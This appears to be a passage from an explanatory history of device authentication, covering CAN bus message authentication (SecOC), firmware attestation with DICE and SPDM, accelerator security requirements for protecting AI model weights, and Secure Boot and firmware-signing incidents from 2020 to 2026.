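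The researchers' report reached the US road safety regulator on July 20, 2015, and Fiat Chrysler filed a recall three days later (NHTSA, 2015), covering about 1.4 million vehicles whose radios had the same software flaws. The company sent owners an update on a USB drive and, according to *NHTSA Recall #15V461000*, had the mobile network operator close the connection through which outsiders could reach the cars. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016) shows that 80% of the vehicles had received the remedy a year later, which left roughly 280,000 without it.

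Both measures closed a way into the car, but the brakes still could not check where a message came from. Another flaw in a connected ECU could therefore lead to the same result.

### Fitting a MAC into eight bytes

AUTOSAR, a consortium of car makers and their suppliers, publishes a standard way to add that check, called Secure Onboard Communication (SecOC). It uses a MAC and a counter, much as the pump could, but has to fit them into the data field of a CAN frame. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024) defines three sets of parameters, called profiles. The one for CAN, Profile 3, works like this:

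```
tag        = first 28 bits of MAC(key, message ID || data || full counter)
data field = data || last 4 bits of counter || tag
```

The sender and receivers share a secret 128-bit key. The MAC covers the message's 16-bit identifier, its data and the full counter, which can be up to 64 bits. The sender transmits only a small part of the MAC and of the counter, then raises the counter by one. Profile 1 sends 24 bits of the MAC and 8 bits of the counter. Profile 2 also sends 24 bits of the MAC but has no counter, so it can't detect a replay. The standard allows Profile 2 only where the ECUs have no synchronized counter.

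A receiver has to work out the full counter from the few bits it gets. Suppose it last accepted message 62, and the next frame carries 1111, the last four bits of 63. The receiver fills in the higher bits from memory, computes the MAC for message 63 and compares the first 28 bits with the tag. The frame after that carries 0000, so the receiver takes the counter to be 64. If an intruder now replays message 62, the frame carries 1110. The receiver takes it for message 78, the next number after 64 that ends in those bits. The check fails because the recorded tag was computed for message 62.

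A failed check might also mean that the receiver has missed a long run of messages. The receiver can therefore retry with the next counter value that fits, here 94, up to a limit set by the manufacturer. If every attempt fails, SecOC drops the message and can report the failure to other software in the ECU. The manufacturer has to decide what a brake controller does without the message it was expecting. The standard also allows an override that lets through messages that fail the check, so the manufacturer has to protect that setting as carefully as the key.

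### Guessing a 24-bit tag

An intruder without the key can still guess the tag. A 24-bit tag has 2²⁴ possible values, so a random guess has about a 1 in 16.8 million chance of being right. The intruder has to send each guess to the receiver as a frame, because only a holder of the key can check whether a tag is right.

At 1,000 guesses a second, the average time to a success is 16,777 seconds, or about 4.7 hours:

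| Tag length | Chance per guess | Average time at 1,000 guesses a second |
|---|---|---|
| 24 bits | 1 in 16.8 million | 4.7 hours |
| 28 bits | 1 in 268 million | 3.1 days |
| 64 bits | 1 in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 million years |

The average assumes that every guess is independent, which fits a car in normal use because each genuine message advances the counter and changes the correct tag. Under this assumption, the chance of guessing a 24-bit tag at least once during a one-hour drive is about 19%. An intruder who had silenced the real sender could keep the message and counter fixed and rule out each tag that failed, which would halve the average time to 2.3 hours.

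The speed of the bus limits how fast an intruder can guess. A full frame takes at least 108 bits, so 1,000 guesses a second would use more than a fifth of a bus that carries 500,000 bits a second, a common speed in cars. An intruder who filled that whole bus with guesses would need about an hour on average, and the car's other functions would be failing in the meantime. A correct guess gets only one frame accepted. That may achieve little if the genuine controller corrects the value a few milliseconds later, but one frame could be enough to unlock a door.

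AUTOSAR notes that the US standards body NIST considers tags of 64 bits or more sufficient against guessing, and leaves the choice of a shorter tag to a security expert. A 64-bit tag would fill the entire data field of a CAN frame.

A limit on failed attempts can make a short tag much harder to guess. If a receiver stopped accepting a type of message after ten failures in one journey, an intruder's chance of guessing a 24-bit tag would fall to about 1 in 1.7 million per journey. If it instead allowed one failure a second, the average time to guess the tag would rise from 4.7 hours to 194 days. But anyone with access to the bus can send ten bad frames, so a strict limit would let an intruder make the brakes ignore genuine requests without guessing a tag.

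SecOC, the software module described in AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication* (2024), limits verification attempts for each received message, but the count returns to zero for the next one, so the limit doesn't slow an intruder down. The retries slightly help the intruder, because each one compares the same guessed tag with the correct tag for another counter value. With four attempts per frame, the average time to guess a 24-bit tag drops to about 1.2 hours. A manufacturer that wants to limit guesses across messages has to build that limit from the failure reports.

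### Bus space, keys and counters

Profile 3 takes up four of the eight data bytes in each frame. If a message needs more than the remaining four, the sender has to split it or put the tag and counter in a second frame, which uses more of the bus. CAN FD, a newer version of CAN, eases this by allowing up to 64 data bytes per frame. SecOC also takes processor time. Fraunhofer IPMS's *CANsec*, a white paper from a German research institute, criticized it for adding software overhead that can put a heavy load on an ECU's processor.

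Key distribution is harder to fix with a faster bus. The ECUs in one car come from many suppliers, and each needs the right keys when it leaves the factory, as does any replacement a garage installs. *LiBrA-CAN*, a 2012 proposal for authentication on CAN, pointed out that diagnostic tools from outside companies would need the key for every message they send or even just listen to. Because the same MAC key is used to create and verify authentication codes, an intruder who breaks into a cheap tool that only reads messages could use its keys to forge them.

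The counters have to survive a restart. In Profile 3, one ECU acts as master and keeps a trip counter in permanent memory, which it raises each time the driver switches on the ignition. The master also raises a second counter at regular intervals and broadcasts both in an authenticated message. Every sender numbers its own messages from the latest increase in either counter. An ECU that restarts while the car is being driven can read the trip counter from memory but loses the other values, so it generally has to wait for the master's next broadcast before it can check commands again. *Extending AUTOSAR's Counter-based Solution for Freshness of Authenticated Messages in Vehicles* examined how this scheme fits with safety constraints and proposed another profile that resynchronizes ECUs faster.

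The standard sometimes favours availability over security. If the message counter reaches its maximum, the sender continues to use that value. AUTOSAR acknowledges that receivers can then no longer detect replays, but says it may still be desirable for the ECUs to keep communicating. A car maker can avoid this situation by making the counters long enough never to run out.

### A valid key in the wrong hands

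SecOC keeps out devices that have no key, but it is much weaker against an ECU that has a key and that an intruder controls. According to Wagner and colleagues, SecOC and most similar schemes rely on group keys, so a compromised ECU can pose as any other ECU whose messages it can receive. They cite an attack on a Tesla Model S in which researchers went from controlling the entertainment system to controlling the car's acceleration.

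Whether SecOC would have stopped the attack on the Jeep depends on which keys the radio would have held. Many radios get louder as the car speeds up, so they need the key that authenticates speed messages, and with that key they can also forge those messages. If braking requests used a key the radio didn't have, the brakes would reject any that it forged. If all the ECUs shared one key, the radio could forge braking requests too, and SecOC would not have stopped the attack.

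Digital signatures would let a controller check messages without being able to sign them, and SecOC supports them in principle. But a receiver needs the whole signature, which Wagner and colleagues put at 32 bytes or more, and a CAN frame holds only eight. They also considered CAN FD's 64 bytes too few. Another method, TESLA (unrelated to the car maker), uses MACs, and the sender reveals each key after it has expired. Receivers have to wait for the key before they can check a message, which makes TESLA unsuitable for brakes.

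Their own design, CAIBA, gets around this by adding a device called an authenticator to the bus. Each sender shares a private source key with the authenticator, in addition to the group key that all the ECUs hold:

```
sender transmits:       MAC(source key, m) XOR MAC(group key, m)
authenticator removes:  MAC(source key, m)
receivers read:         MAC(group key, m)
```

XOR combines two strings of bits so that applying the same string twice cancels it out. The authenticator computes the source tag while the frame is still on the wires and flips the corresponding bits, leaving an ordinary group tag. If the radio forges a braking request, it can produce the group tag but not the braking controller's source tag. The authenticator's changes then leave an invalid tag, and the receivers reject the message. The authenticator can't forge messages itself because it doesn't have the group key. In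 tests the prototype was more than 99.99% reliable. ECUs that already check SecOC tags can receive these messages without changes, but every protected sender has to be modified.

Even perfect source authentication can't stop malicious commands from a legitimate controller that an intruder has taken over. If an intruder takes over the software of a driver-assistance ECU that is authorised to request hard braking, its requests still come from the right source, with a new counter value and a correct tag. Signed firmware makes such a takeover harder but doesn't rule it out. The brake controller's remaining defence is to check the request itself, for example by refusing a command meant for parking when the wheels are turning at motorway speed.

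### Adoption by 2025

Wagner and colleagues reported in 2025 that several vendors were adopting SecOC. They compared it with 21 other schemes for protecting CAN and with intrusion detection systems, which watch the bus for suspicious behaviour, and found a significant drawback in each. They were promoting a competing design, but the weakness they found in SecOC follows directly from its use of a shared key. Engineers have developed CANsec for the third generation of CAN, which moves the protection from the ECU's higher-level software to the layer that handles the frames.

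Regulation has given manufacturers a stronger reason to authenticate commands. The European Union has applied UN Regulation No. 155 to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. To get a vehicle type approved, a manufacturer must have a system for managing cybersecurity and show that it has assessed and reduced the risks to that type. The regulation lists malicious messages on the internal network among those risks, but it doesn't require SecOC or a minimum tag length.

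Older cars will remain exposed for a long time. Adrian Colyer's 2015 review of the Koscher paper put the average age of a car on US roads at 11.5 years. Thieves already exploit the lack of authentication, using devices that Wagner and colleagues say criminals can buy on the dark web.

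## Late 2010s onward: processors, devices and AI accelerators attest to one another

A server has the same problem inside its case. Its network cards, drives and accelerators run their own firmware, as does its management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff restart or repair the server remotely. Many of these devices can read and write the server's memory directly, so a malicious one can steal or change data without sending the main processor a command.

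In measured boot, a TPM records the code that the main processor loads, including any start-up code on an expansion card, but not the firmware that the card's own processor runs. An intruder could therefore replace a network card's firmware without changing any register in the server's TPM. The whole card might also be a fake. De Freitas, Simplicio and colleagues (2026), in *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections*, consider an attacker in the supply chain who swaps a genuine device for a malicious one during shipping, and a worker on a laptop assembly line who solders in an extra spying component.

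### A key that depends on the firmware

To prove what firmware it is running, a device needs a key that other firmware can't use. A TPM is a lot of hardware to add to a sensor or a network card, so the Trusted Computing Group designed a lighter method, the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE). *The Lazarus Effect* (2020) describes its main ingredients as a secret unique to the device and a latch that protects it. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), which updates a 2018 specification, sets out what happens each time the device restarts:

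1. The engine hashes the first layer of firmware before that layer runs.
2. It combines the hash with the device secret to make a new secret, the compound device identifier (CDI).
3. It blocks access to the device secret and erases any traces of it from memory.
4. It starts the first layer and gives it the CDI.

The first layer can then make key pairs from the CDI. In the version that *A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation* (2022) describes, it makes two:

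```
CDI        = HMAC(device secret, H(layer 1))
DeviceID   = key pair made from the CDI
alias key  = key pair made from the CDI and H(layer 2)
```

Layer 1 uses the DeviceID private key to sign a certificate for the alias key. It passes the alias key and the certificate, but not the DeviceID private key, to layer 2, which contains the device's main program and uses the alias key to identify itself to other machines.

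If an intruder replaces layer 2 of a network card's firmware, layer 1 is still sound, so it hashes the new program and makes a different alias key. If the intruder replaces layer 1 instead, the CDI changes, and so does the DeviceID. The malicious code can't calculate the old CDI because the engine blocked access to the device secret before the code started, so it can't use the old DeviceID key, and any certificate the manufacturer issued for that key is useless to it. Unlike a TPM, which reports measurements with a key that stays the same, a DICE device loses its old keys when its firmware changes.

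A legitimate update to layer 1, such as a security patch, also gives the card a new identity, which the manufacturer may have to certify again. Manufacturers can avoid this by building layer 1 permanently into the chip, but then they can't patch it. The change of identity is useful if a flaw in the old firmware has leaked its CDI. A thief with the leaked value can impersonate the card running the old version, but can't calculate the patched version's CDI.

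The engine doesn't measure itself. *The Lazarus Effect* described the standard as requiring unmodifiable software to calculate the CDI, but the 2024 specification also allows an engine that its manufacturer can update. Such an update doesn't normally change the CDI, so other machines can't use the CDI to detect it, and the Trusted Computing Group says customers must trust the update process. DICE also measures code only at start-up. *A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation* reports an attack that exploits the gap between checking code and using it, and says the attack applies to every variant of DICE attestation because it targets the top layer of firmware.

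### An SPDM exchange

The server and the card also need a common way to use these keys. DMTF, an industry standards body, published one in *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2019). SPDM works over several kinds of connection, and ISO/IEC's *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026) made it an international standard. If the server starts the exchange and the card supports every step, it goes like this:

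1. *Version and algorithms.* The server asks which versions of SPDM the card supports and which requests it can answer. It then lists the cryptographic algorithms it can use, and the card chooses from them.
2. *Certificates.* The server asks for hashes of the card's certificates. If they match certificates it has already stored, it can skip the download. Otherwise it fetches a chain of certificates that leads from a root authority to the card's key.
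3. *Challenge.* The server sends a nonce. The card signs the nonce together with a transcript of the messages so far, and the server checks the signature against its own transcript.
4. *Measurements.* The server asks for measurements of the card's firmware and settings. The card signs them, and the server can compare them with the values it expects.
5. *Key exchange.* The two sides use temporary keys to agree on a shared secret, and the card signs this part of the exchange as well. Each side then confirms that it has the secret.
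6. *Protected session.* Both sides use keys made from the shared secret to encrypt and authenticate later messages, including commands.

The transcript protects the first step, which takes place before the two sides share a key. An intruder could delete the strong algorithms from the server's list so that the card chooses a weak one. The card would then sign a transcript that differs from the server's, and the check would fail.

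A fake card can relay the server's challenge to a genuine card, but the key exchange limits what this achieves. If the fake card passes on the genuine card's messages unchanged, it can't derive the shared secret and so can't read the session. If it substitutes its own temporary key, the genuine card's signature no longer matches.

SPDM and DICE work well together. Version 1.4 of DMTF's *SPDM Specification* allows a device to sign with an alias key that depends on its firmware, and in September 2025 the Trusted Computing Group updated a document on combining the two systems. SPDM strongly recommends, but doesn't require, a different permanent key for each device, and it doesn't specify how the manufacturer should create or protect that key. Most of the exchange is also optional. A device can comply with the standard without supporting certificates, challenges, measurements or protected sessions,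 so a buyer can't assume that a device advertised as supporting SPDM has any of these features.

### Trying it at start-up

The server can also prove its identity to the card. This is useful for a drive that should release its data only to one server. De Freitas and colleagues built a system in which every device makes this check. They modified UEFI firmware to authenticate devices on USB and on PCI Express (PCIe), the fast connection that servers use for cards and drives. In their design, no device may assume that the firmware is genuine, so each one authenticates the firmware in turn. They ran everything in an emulator, which imitates a computer in software, and tested four cases:

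| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Genuine firmware and devices | The machine started normally |
| Modified firmware | The hash didn't match, and the machine stopped |
| Modified firmware with a matching hash, signed with an unrecognized key | The signature check failed, and the machine stopped |
| Devices without the expected certificate | The firmware refused to use them |

In the last case, the machine couldn't start Linux. All the emulated devices shared one certificate, so the firmware rejected the system drive along with all the others. A real machine would need a separate certificate for each device, and its owner would need a plan in case the drive fails its check.

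The researchers started the system 10,000 times with SPDM and 10,000 times without it, and excluded about 2% of the measurements as outliers. SPDM raised the average number of processor instructions up to the login prompt from 10.2 billion to 11.5 billion (about 13%), and the number of processor cycles from 12.4 billion to 13.4 billion (about 8%). At the processor's top speed, the extra cycles add about 0.3 seconds to a start-up that takes 3.9 seconds of processor time. The delay is small, but the researchers can't use the emulator to measure how long the weak processor in a real drive would take to make its signatures. They plan to build a custom device to find out.

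The prototype also has gaps that a product would have to close. It stores the firmware's private key among the ordinary UEFI settings, which the researchers treat as open to tampering. The protection ends when the firmware hands control to Linux, which has no record of the earlier checks and may start using a device that the firmware rejected.

### Letting an accelerator into a protected virtual machine

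Several customers often share one server in a cloud data centre. Each customer's software runs in a virtual machine, and a program called the hypervisor divides the hardware among the virtual machines. Newer processors can protect a virtual machine's memory so that even the hypervisor can't read it, although later physical attacks have weakened that protection. An accelerator is outside the protected area, so without further arrangements the virtual machine has to encrypt its data and copy it into ordinary memory for the accelerator to fetch.

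Two additions to PCIe let the accelerator use the protected memory directly. The first encrypts the link and adds a MAC to its traffic, so that a device spliced into the connection can't read, change or replay data without detection. The second is the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), which governs how a virtual machine accepts a device. TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the general name for a protected area of this kind. The process runs as follows:

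1. The processor's security firmware opens an SPDM session with the accelerator and uses it to set up the keys for the encrypted link.
2. The hypervisor assigns the accelerator, or part of it, to the virtual machine.
3. The security firmware tells the accelerator to lock its configuration. The accelerator does so and returns a nonce.
4. The virtual machine examines the accelerator's certificates, its measurements and a report of its locked configuration.
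5. If the virtual machine accepts them, the security firmware sends a start command containing the nonce. The accelerator can then read and write the protected memory that the virtual machine has opened to it.

The lock guards against anyone changing the accelerator's settings between the check and the start. Without it, a malicious hypervisor could show the virtual machine a properly configured accelerator, then change the settings just before the data arrived. If anyone changes a locked setting, the accelerator goes into an error state and stops working with the protected data. The nonce ties the start command to that lock, so an intruder can't reuse a start command from an earlier lock.

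TDISP protects the customer's data but can't guarantee service, because the hypervisor still controls whether the virtual machine gets an accelerator and can take it away at any time.

### Who checks an accelerator's report

An accelerator's attestation follows the same pattern as a TPM quote. For NVIDIA's data-centre processors, the certificates behind the signature lead back to NVIDIA, which also publishes the reference values. NVIDIA therefore vouches for the chip and decides which measurements are correct, and it also writes the firmware. The attestation report doesn't identify the model running on the chip, so verifying the model requires separate evidence.

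*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a protected environment in the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code. A customer who accepts a Blackwell chip's report must therefore also trust the main processor. The draft standard adds that commercial products don't claim to resist physical attacks. It cites a 2024 research design, Ascend-CC, in which the accelerator controls its own memory isolation and the main processor is outside the trusted computing base.

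The software that checks these reports can be a weak point. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) explains that every protected platform has its own report format, so existing verifiers need separate code for each one. Trustee, an open-source verifier, counts Intel's and AMD's systems as four platforms because Microsoft's Azure cloud wraps each kind of report in its own way. This code processes data that an attacker may have written. A bug in the code for one rarely used platform could let an attacker take over the verifier and approve false reports for all the others.

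In TrustMee, each report identifies the program that can check it. The verifier hashes this program and runs it in a sandbox, which limits the damage it can do. In tests, this added less than 3 milliseconds for AMD's system. Because the machine being checked chooses the program, the verifier compares the program's hash or signer with a list of approved ones. Somebody still has to decide that the program checks reports correctly before adding it to the list.

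OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for a root of trust, so outsiders can examine them for flaws or back doors. OpenTitan is a project to build a security chip that can check a machine's firmware and hold its keys. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed together, is a block of circuitry that chip makers can include in a processor, accelerator or drive. It uses DICE to give the chip an identity based on its firmware. Outsiders still have to trust the factory, because a published design doesn't prove that a finished chip matches it.

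### Accelerators that hold model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model. "SL5", or Security Level 5, comes from a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation on protecting weights. It describes security that could plausibly stop the world's most capable spying agencies. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their draft asks the following of accelerators that hold the most sensitive models:

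| Area | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Identity | The chip proves its identity with a key built in during manufacture |
| Attestation | It signs its boot measurements so that others can check them without trusting the server |
| Firmware | It accepts only firmware signed by its manufacturer, even if an intruder controls the server |
| Other code | It checks a signature on all code before running it |
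| Memory | The chip decides which parts of its memory the server can reach |
| Links | Accelerators authenticate one another and encrypt all data between them |
| Tampering | Protection covers the computing cores and memory, where data is unencrypted |

Data must arrive encrypted, and the accelerator must block the server's access to the relevant memory before decrypting the data. It must encrypt the results before restoring access. An intruder who controlled the server could then delay or discard data, but not read it.

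Checking a signature on every piece of code isn't enough to protect the weights. Suppose one approved operation copies a block of memory and another returns results to the server. An intruder who controls the server could alternate between them to extract the weights piece by piece, even though the accelerator authenticated each operation correctly. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current products lack mechanisms to prevent it. The accelerator's firmware could prevent it by accepting operations only in an approved order. Alternatively, engineers could combine many operations into a few larger programs and check those for leaks, both separately and in combination. The second approach avoids waiting for the chip maker but may be more work for the AI company.

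The task force behind the draft wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. Hardware security features take years to develop, so the task force lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. It urges companies to approach chip makers while new designs are still at the architecture stage.

### Chips that accept only authorized rules

The SL5 requirements would help an AI company keep intruders out. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes using similar hardware to hold companies and governments to agreed rules. ARIA, a British research funding agency, commissioned the work.

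Petrie and colleagues propose a sealed enclosure containing the AI chip and a second chip called the guarantee processor. They suggest building the guarantee processor by extending OpenTitan or Caliptra. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, so it can sign statements about how the owner uses the chip. Guarantee processors in different enclosures could combine their records and certify, for example, that a training run stayed below a limit on computation without revealing the exact amount. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the signing key and could also permanently disable the AI chip.

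The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size without a licence. New rules would arrive as signed firmware updates. If an agreement gave five states one signing key each and required four signatures for any change, the processor would install a new rule only if it found four valid signatures. To stop an owner from keeping old rules by refusing updates, it could block the AI chip unless it received an update about every three months. The agreement could give anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states authority over the rules.

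Petrie and colleagues argue that states competing over AI won't restrict themselves unless they can confirm that their rivals are doing the same. Ordinary inspections could reveal military or commercial secrets, and it would be very hard to find an inspector that every major power trusts. A chip with a public design could do part of that inspector's job. Enforcement would also work against groups undeterred by threats of punishment.

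They support this with a simple model of when states would keep to an agreement. It would be stable if a state that broke it had at most a 75% chance of winning the resulting race, if an uncoordinated race carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and if no state valued winning at more than about 1.5 times the existing balance. These figures are close to break-even. If the agreement is worth 1 to a state, and defeat or catastrophe is worth 0, breaking it is worth about 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.01. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how leaders judge those risks.

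The obvious objection is that anyone who controlled enough signing keys could restrict or stop most of the world's advanced AI chips. The chips might also stop by accident if key holders couldn't agree on the next update. Stallman's question about whom a computer should take its orders from therefore applies here too. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that the potential for abuse is significant. They suggest requiring several major states to approve every rule, or using the chips only to verify claims. Shared approval would make it harder for one state to misuse the system, but it would do little for states without a key or for owners who disagree with all the key holders. Verification alone avoids most of this problem but gives up enforcement.

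The technology also isn't ready. Petrie and colleagues estimated that the physical security and verification methods could take several years to develop, and they found no existing standard for tamper protection suited to AI chips. Early versions might have to rely on locks, seals and cameras. Petrie and colleagues expected US export controls to create some of the demand for the technology, especially a January 2025 framework that required security measures in certain foreign data centres. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that framework.

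Even with a finished system, a state that can make its own chips could leave the agreement by making chips without guarantee processors. The guarantee processor also monitors only the computation, not what people do with the result. If a model searches a program for security flaws, the guarantee processor can't determine whether the user intends to repair or exploit them.

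## 2020 to 2026: stolen keys, flawed signed code and physical attacks

Every method since the signed boot of 1997 depends on a vendor's signature or on a key inside a chip. These methods are secure only if the vendor knows what it is signing, keeps its private key secret and keeps serious flaws out of the signed code. The machine must also check the signature correctly, and its hardware must be free from tampering. Between 2020 and 2026, each of these conditions failed in a widely used product.

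### A backdoor that the vendor signed

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and governments use to manage their networks. Intruders got into the company's build system, the computers that turn source code into a finished program. Whenever a build of Orion started, their malware replaced a source file with an altered version while the compiler ran, then restored the original. SolarWinds signed the result and published it in ordinary updates between March and June 2020.

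Up to 18,000 customers installed the backdoor. The intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, then broke into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor that December while investigating a theft of its own tools.

The customers' signature checks correctly showed that the update came from SolarWinds and had not been altered since SolarWinds signed it, but the attackers had altered it before it was signed. Customers who installed updates promptly were therefore more exposed than those who ignored them.

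### Keys labelled "DO NOT TRUST"

Anyone with the private half of a PC's platform key can authorize a new key exchange key, use that new key to change the allowed list, and make the firmware accept malware as approved code. Each PC maker is supposed to generate its own platform key and keep the private half secret.

In July 2024 Binarly, a firmware security company, reported that hundreds of device models had shipped with test keys instead, a problem it called PKfail. American Megatrends International (AMI), which writes firmware for many PC makers, had generated the keys and probably supplied them as examples. Some had "DO NOT SHIP" or "DO NOT TRUST" in their names, but firmware doesn't check a key's name.

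Security Boulevard's *PKfail* (2024) relayed an early count of 813 products. By September, Binarly's researchers knew of 972 device models and about 20 test keys. Roughly 490 of the models used a key whose private half had been on the code-sharing site GitHub since 2022, according to TechSpot, so an intruder didn't need to steal it.

CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, advised owners to install new firmware and pointed them to a tool from Microsoft and its partners that replaces the platform key. Both fixes depend on the owner hearing of the problem.

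### Old bootloaders that still pass

BlackLotus is a bootkit, a type of malware that starts before the operating system. The security company ESET confirmed in March 2023 that it could bypass Secure Boot on fully updated Windows 11 PCs. Microsoft had released a new boot manager in January 2022 that fixed the flaw BlackLotus used, but the old one still had a valid signature, so BlackLotus brought its own copy of the old one. An intruder needed administrator rights to install BlackLotus, but it then ran underneath Windows and could switch off the system's defences.

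The same thing can happen with any program that Microsoft has signed for another company. In January 2025 ESET described a flawed program that came with seven products for restoring PCs, and in June Binarly described one in a firmware update tool for rugged tablets. Most PCs accept Microsoft's third-party certificate, so an intruder could use either program on a PC that had never had the product installed. Microsoft added both to the forbidden list. It had to list 14 files for the flaw in the tablet tool because it found the same flaw in other files.

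The forbidden list has little room. Many PCs reserve about 32 kilobytes for it, and each entry takes 48 bytes (32 for the hash and 16 for a label that identifies its owner), so the list can hold at most about 680 hashes. In 2020, the response to one flaw, BootHole, in the bootloader that most Linux systems use, added 150 hashes and three certificates, which took up about a third of the space.

Microsoft could save space by blocking a whole certificate. One entry for its 2011 Windows certificate would block every boot manager signed under it, including all those BlackLotus could use and those on installation discs, recovery drives and old backups. A PC without a newer boot manager would not start. Microsoft therefore released its fix in May 2023 disabled by default, and administrators had to prepare their machines before turning it on.

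Version-based revocation needs much less space. The developers of Shim, the Linux bootloader that Microsoft signs, designed a scheme called Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT), in which each component has a generation number that its developers raise after fixing a serious flaw. The PC stores the lowest number it will accept:

```
numbers in the bootloader:   shim 4, grub 3
minimums stored on the PC:   shim 4, grub 4
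result:                      Shim refuses to start grub
```

Raising one number blocks every older version, however many builds each distribution has made. But the scheme only covers components that have such numbers, and it can't block a flaw that nobody has reported. It can also disable working machines. In August 2024 Microsoft raised the minimum through a Windows update. Microsoft meant to exclude PCs that also ran Linux, but its detection missed some of them, and their owners got a message ending in "Security Policy Violation". In *The Boot War*, a personal blog post, spendergast (2026) recalls the episode as a disaster for Linux users.

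### What happened when the 2011 certificates expired

Microsoft's original Secure Boot certificates had a lifetime of about 15 years. Windows Latest's *Microsoft: Don't panic if you missed the Windows 11 Secure Boot update* (2026) gives these dates:

| 2011 certificate | Use | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Key exchange key | Authorizing changes to the allowed and forbidden lists | June 24, 2026 |
| Third-party certificate | Signing Shim, other companies' bootloaders and expansion-card code | June 27, 2026 |
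| Windows certificate | Signing the Windows boot manager | October 19, 2026 |

In *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), published that February, Microsoft said that PCs without the new 2023 certificates would start normally and keep receiving ordinary Windows updates. Some Linux users expected their machines to stop starting in June. Microsoft (2026) repeated its statement on June 29, after the first two expiry dates had passed, in a notice for owners whose PCs couldn't install the replacements. It said the same in the release notes for a September update, *September 8, 2026—KB5124008* (2026), and added that it would go on distributing certificates for months. The Bulgarian news site Fakti reported no change after the October expiry date in *Windows is moving to a new version of Secure Boot*.

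PCs kept starting because their firmware doesn't check certificate expiry dates. *Secure Boot and Microsoft CA Rollover* (2026), a notice to Linux distributions, explains that the UEFI specification expects firmware to ignore the dates and check only the signature. *No, your Secure Boot certificate is not expiring in June*, by the Linux company CIQ, explains that firmware can't reliably verify the clock so early in the start-up. By giving up expiry, Secure Boot avoids the dependence on a clock that Denning and Sacco's timestamps required.

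The expiry date is a deadline for Microsoft to stop signing with the old key. After that, a PC that never received the new key exchange key can't get new entries for its forbidden list, so the next malware like BlackLotus could attack it using a bootloader that updated PCs already reject. Microsoft describes this as a gradual loss of protection rather than an immediate risk. Expiry also doesn't invalidate existing signatures. A PC still accepts a flawed boot manager from before 2022 if its forbidden list doesn't cover it, and would likewise accept new malware signed with a stolen copy of the 2011 key.

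The expiring certificates were hard to replace. The PC maker has to authorize a new key exchange key with its platform key, and some machines also need new firmware. Microsoft paused the change on PCs with known faults and told owners of some other PCs that their hardware or firmware didn't support the automatic update. The makers of those PCs may no longer support them.

Replacing the certificates can also interfere with BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows. BitLocker can seal its key to a TPM register that covers the Secure Boot lists, so mishandling the change can lock the disk. Windows Latest's *Microsoft admits it can't fix Windows 11 Secure Boot problems* (2026) describes an administrator of more than 7,000 HP computers who found in tests that installing the certificates made BitLocker require a recovery key. On one model, reverting to an earlier version of HP's firmware fixed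 the problem. HP had acknowledged in May that some of its April firmware could corrupt the measurements.

Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Secure Boot certificates have expired* (2026) reported that engineers at a Microsoft session on July 15 confirmed that a PC left on a shelf for months still gets the 2023 certificates when it next connects to Windows Update. The firmware ignores dates, so it can accept a change that Microsoft signed before the deadline.

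Linux distributions prepared for the change by using two signatures. Red Hat released a version of Shim on June 10 that Microsoft had signed with both its 2011 and 2023 certificates. According to Red Hat's *Secure Boot Certificate Changes in 2026*, this version starts on any PC that has either certificate. Microsoft also divided its third-party certificate into one for bootloaders and one for expansion-card code. As Microsoft explains, an owner can now accept a graphics card's start-up code without accepting every third-party bootloader.

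Separate certificates for Windows Update expire in May and June 2027. Help Net Security's *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* (2026) reports that PCs without replacement certificates will then lose access to the service. Owners of supported versions can restore access by installing the missing update by hand.

### Faults in the checks themselves

In February 2025 Google researchers disclosed a flaw in how AMD processors check microcode, the low-level instructions that determine how a processor carries out each operation. AMD distributes signed microcode to correct faults in chips already sold. The signature covers a hash of the microcode, and AMD computed that hash using a MAC with the same key in every chip. A MAC protects a message only while its key is secret. With the MAC AMD chose, anyone who knows the key can construct different microcode with the same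 tag, and the original signature is then valid for it too.

The researchers found that AMD's key was an example printed in a public standards document. They made their own microcode, which the processors accepted as AMD's, and used it to make the random number instruction always return 4. An attacker needs full control of the server's main operating system to do this, but protected virtual machines are supposed to keep data safe even from someone with that control. AMD corrected the check with an update that uses a proper hash, and customers can use attestation to see whether a server has the update.

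Server management controllers had similar problems. In September 2025 Binarly described two ways around the signature check on Supermicro's controllers. The controller hashed the parts of an update listed in a table, but the table came with the update, so an attacker could write one that directed the check to genuine code while the controller installed something else. One method bypassed Supermicro's January fix for a related flaw. The other defeated the controller's hardware root of trust as well as the signature check. Malicious firmware on such a controller can survive reinstallation of the server's operating system.

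A flaw in AMI's management software, public since March 2025, let outsiders into the controller running it without a password. The controller decided whether a request was internal by reading a field that the sender could fill in. The authentication protocols of 1978 were meant to prevent this mistake of trusting a sender's own claim about where a request came from. By June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had listed the flaw as one that attackers were using.

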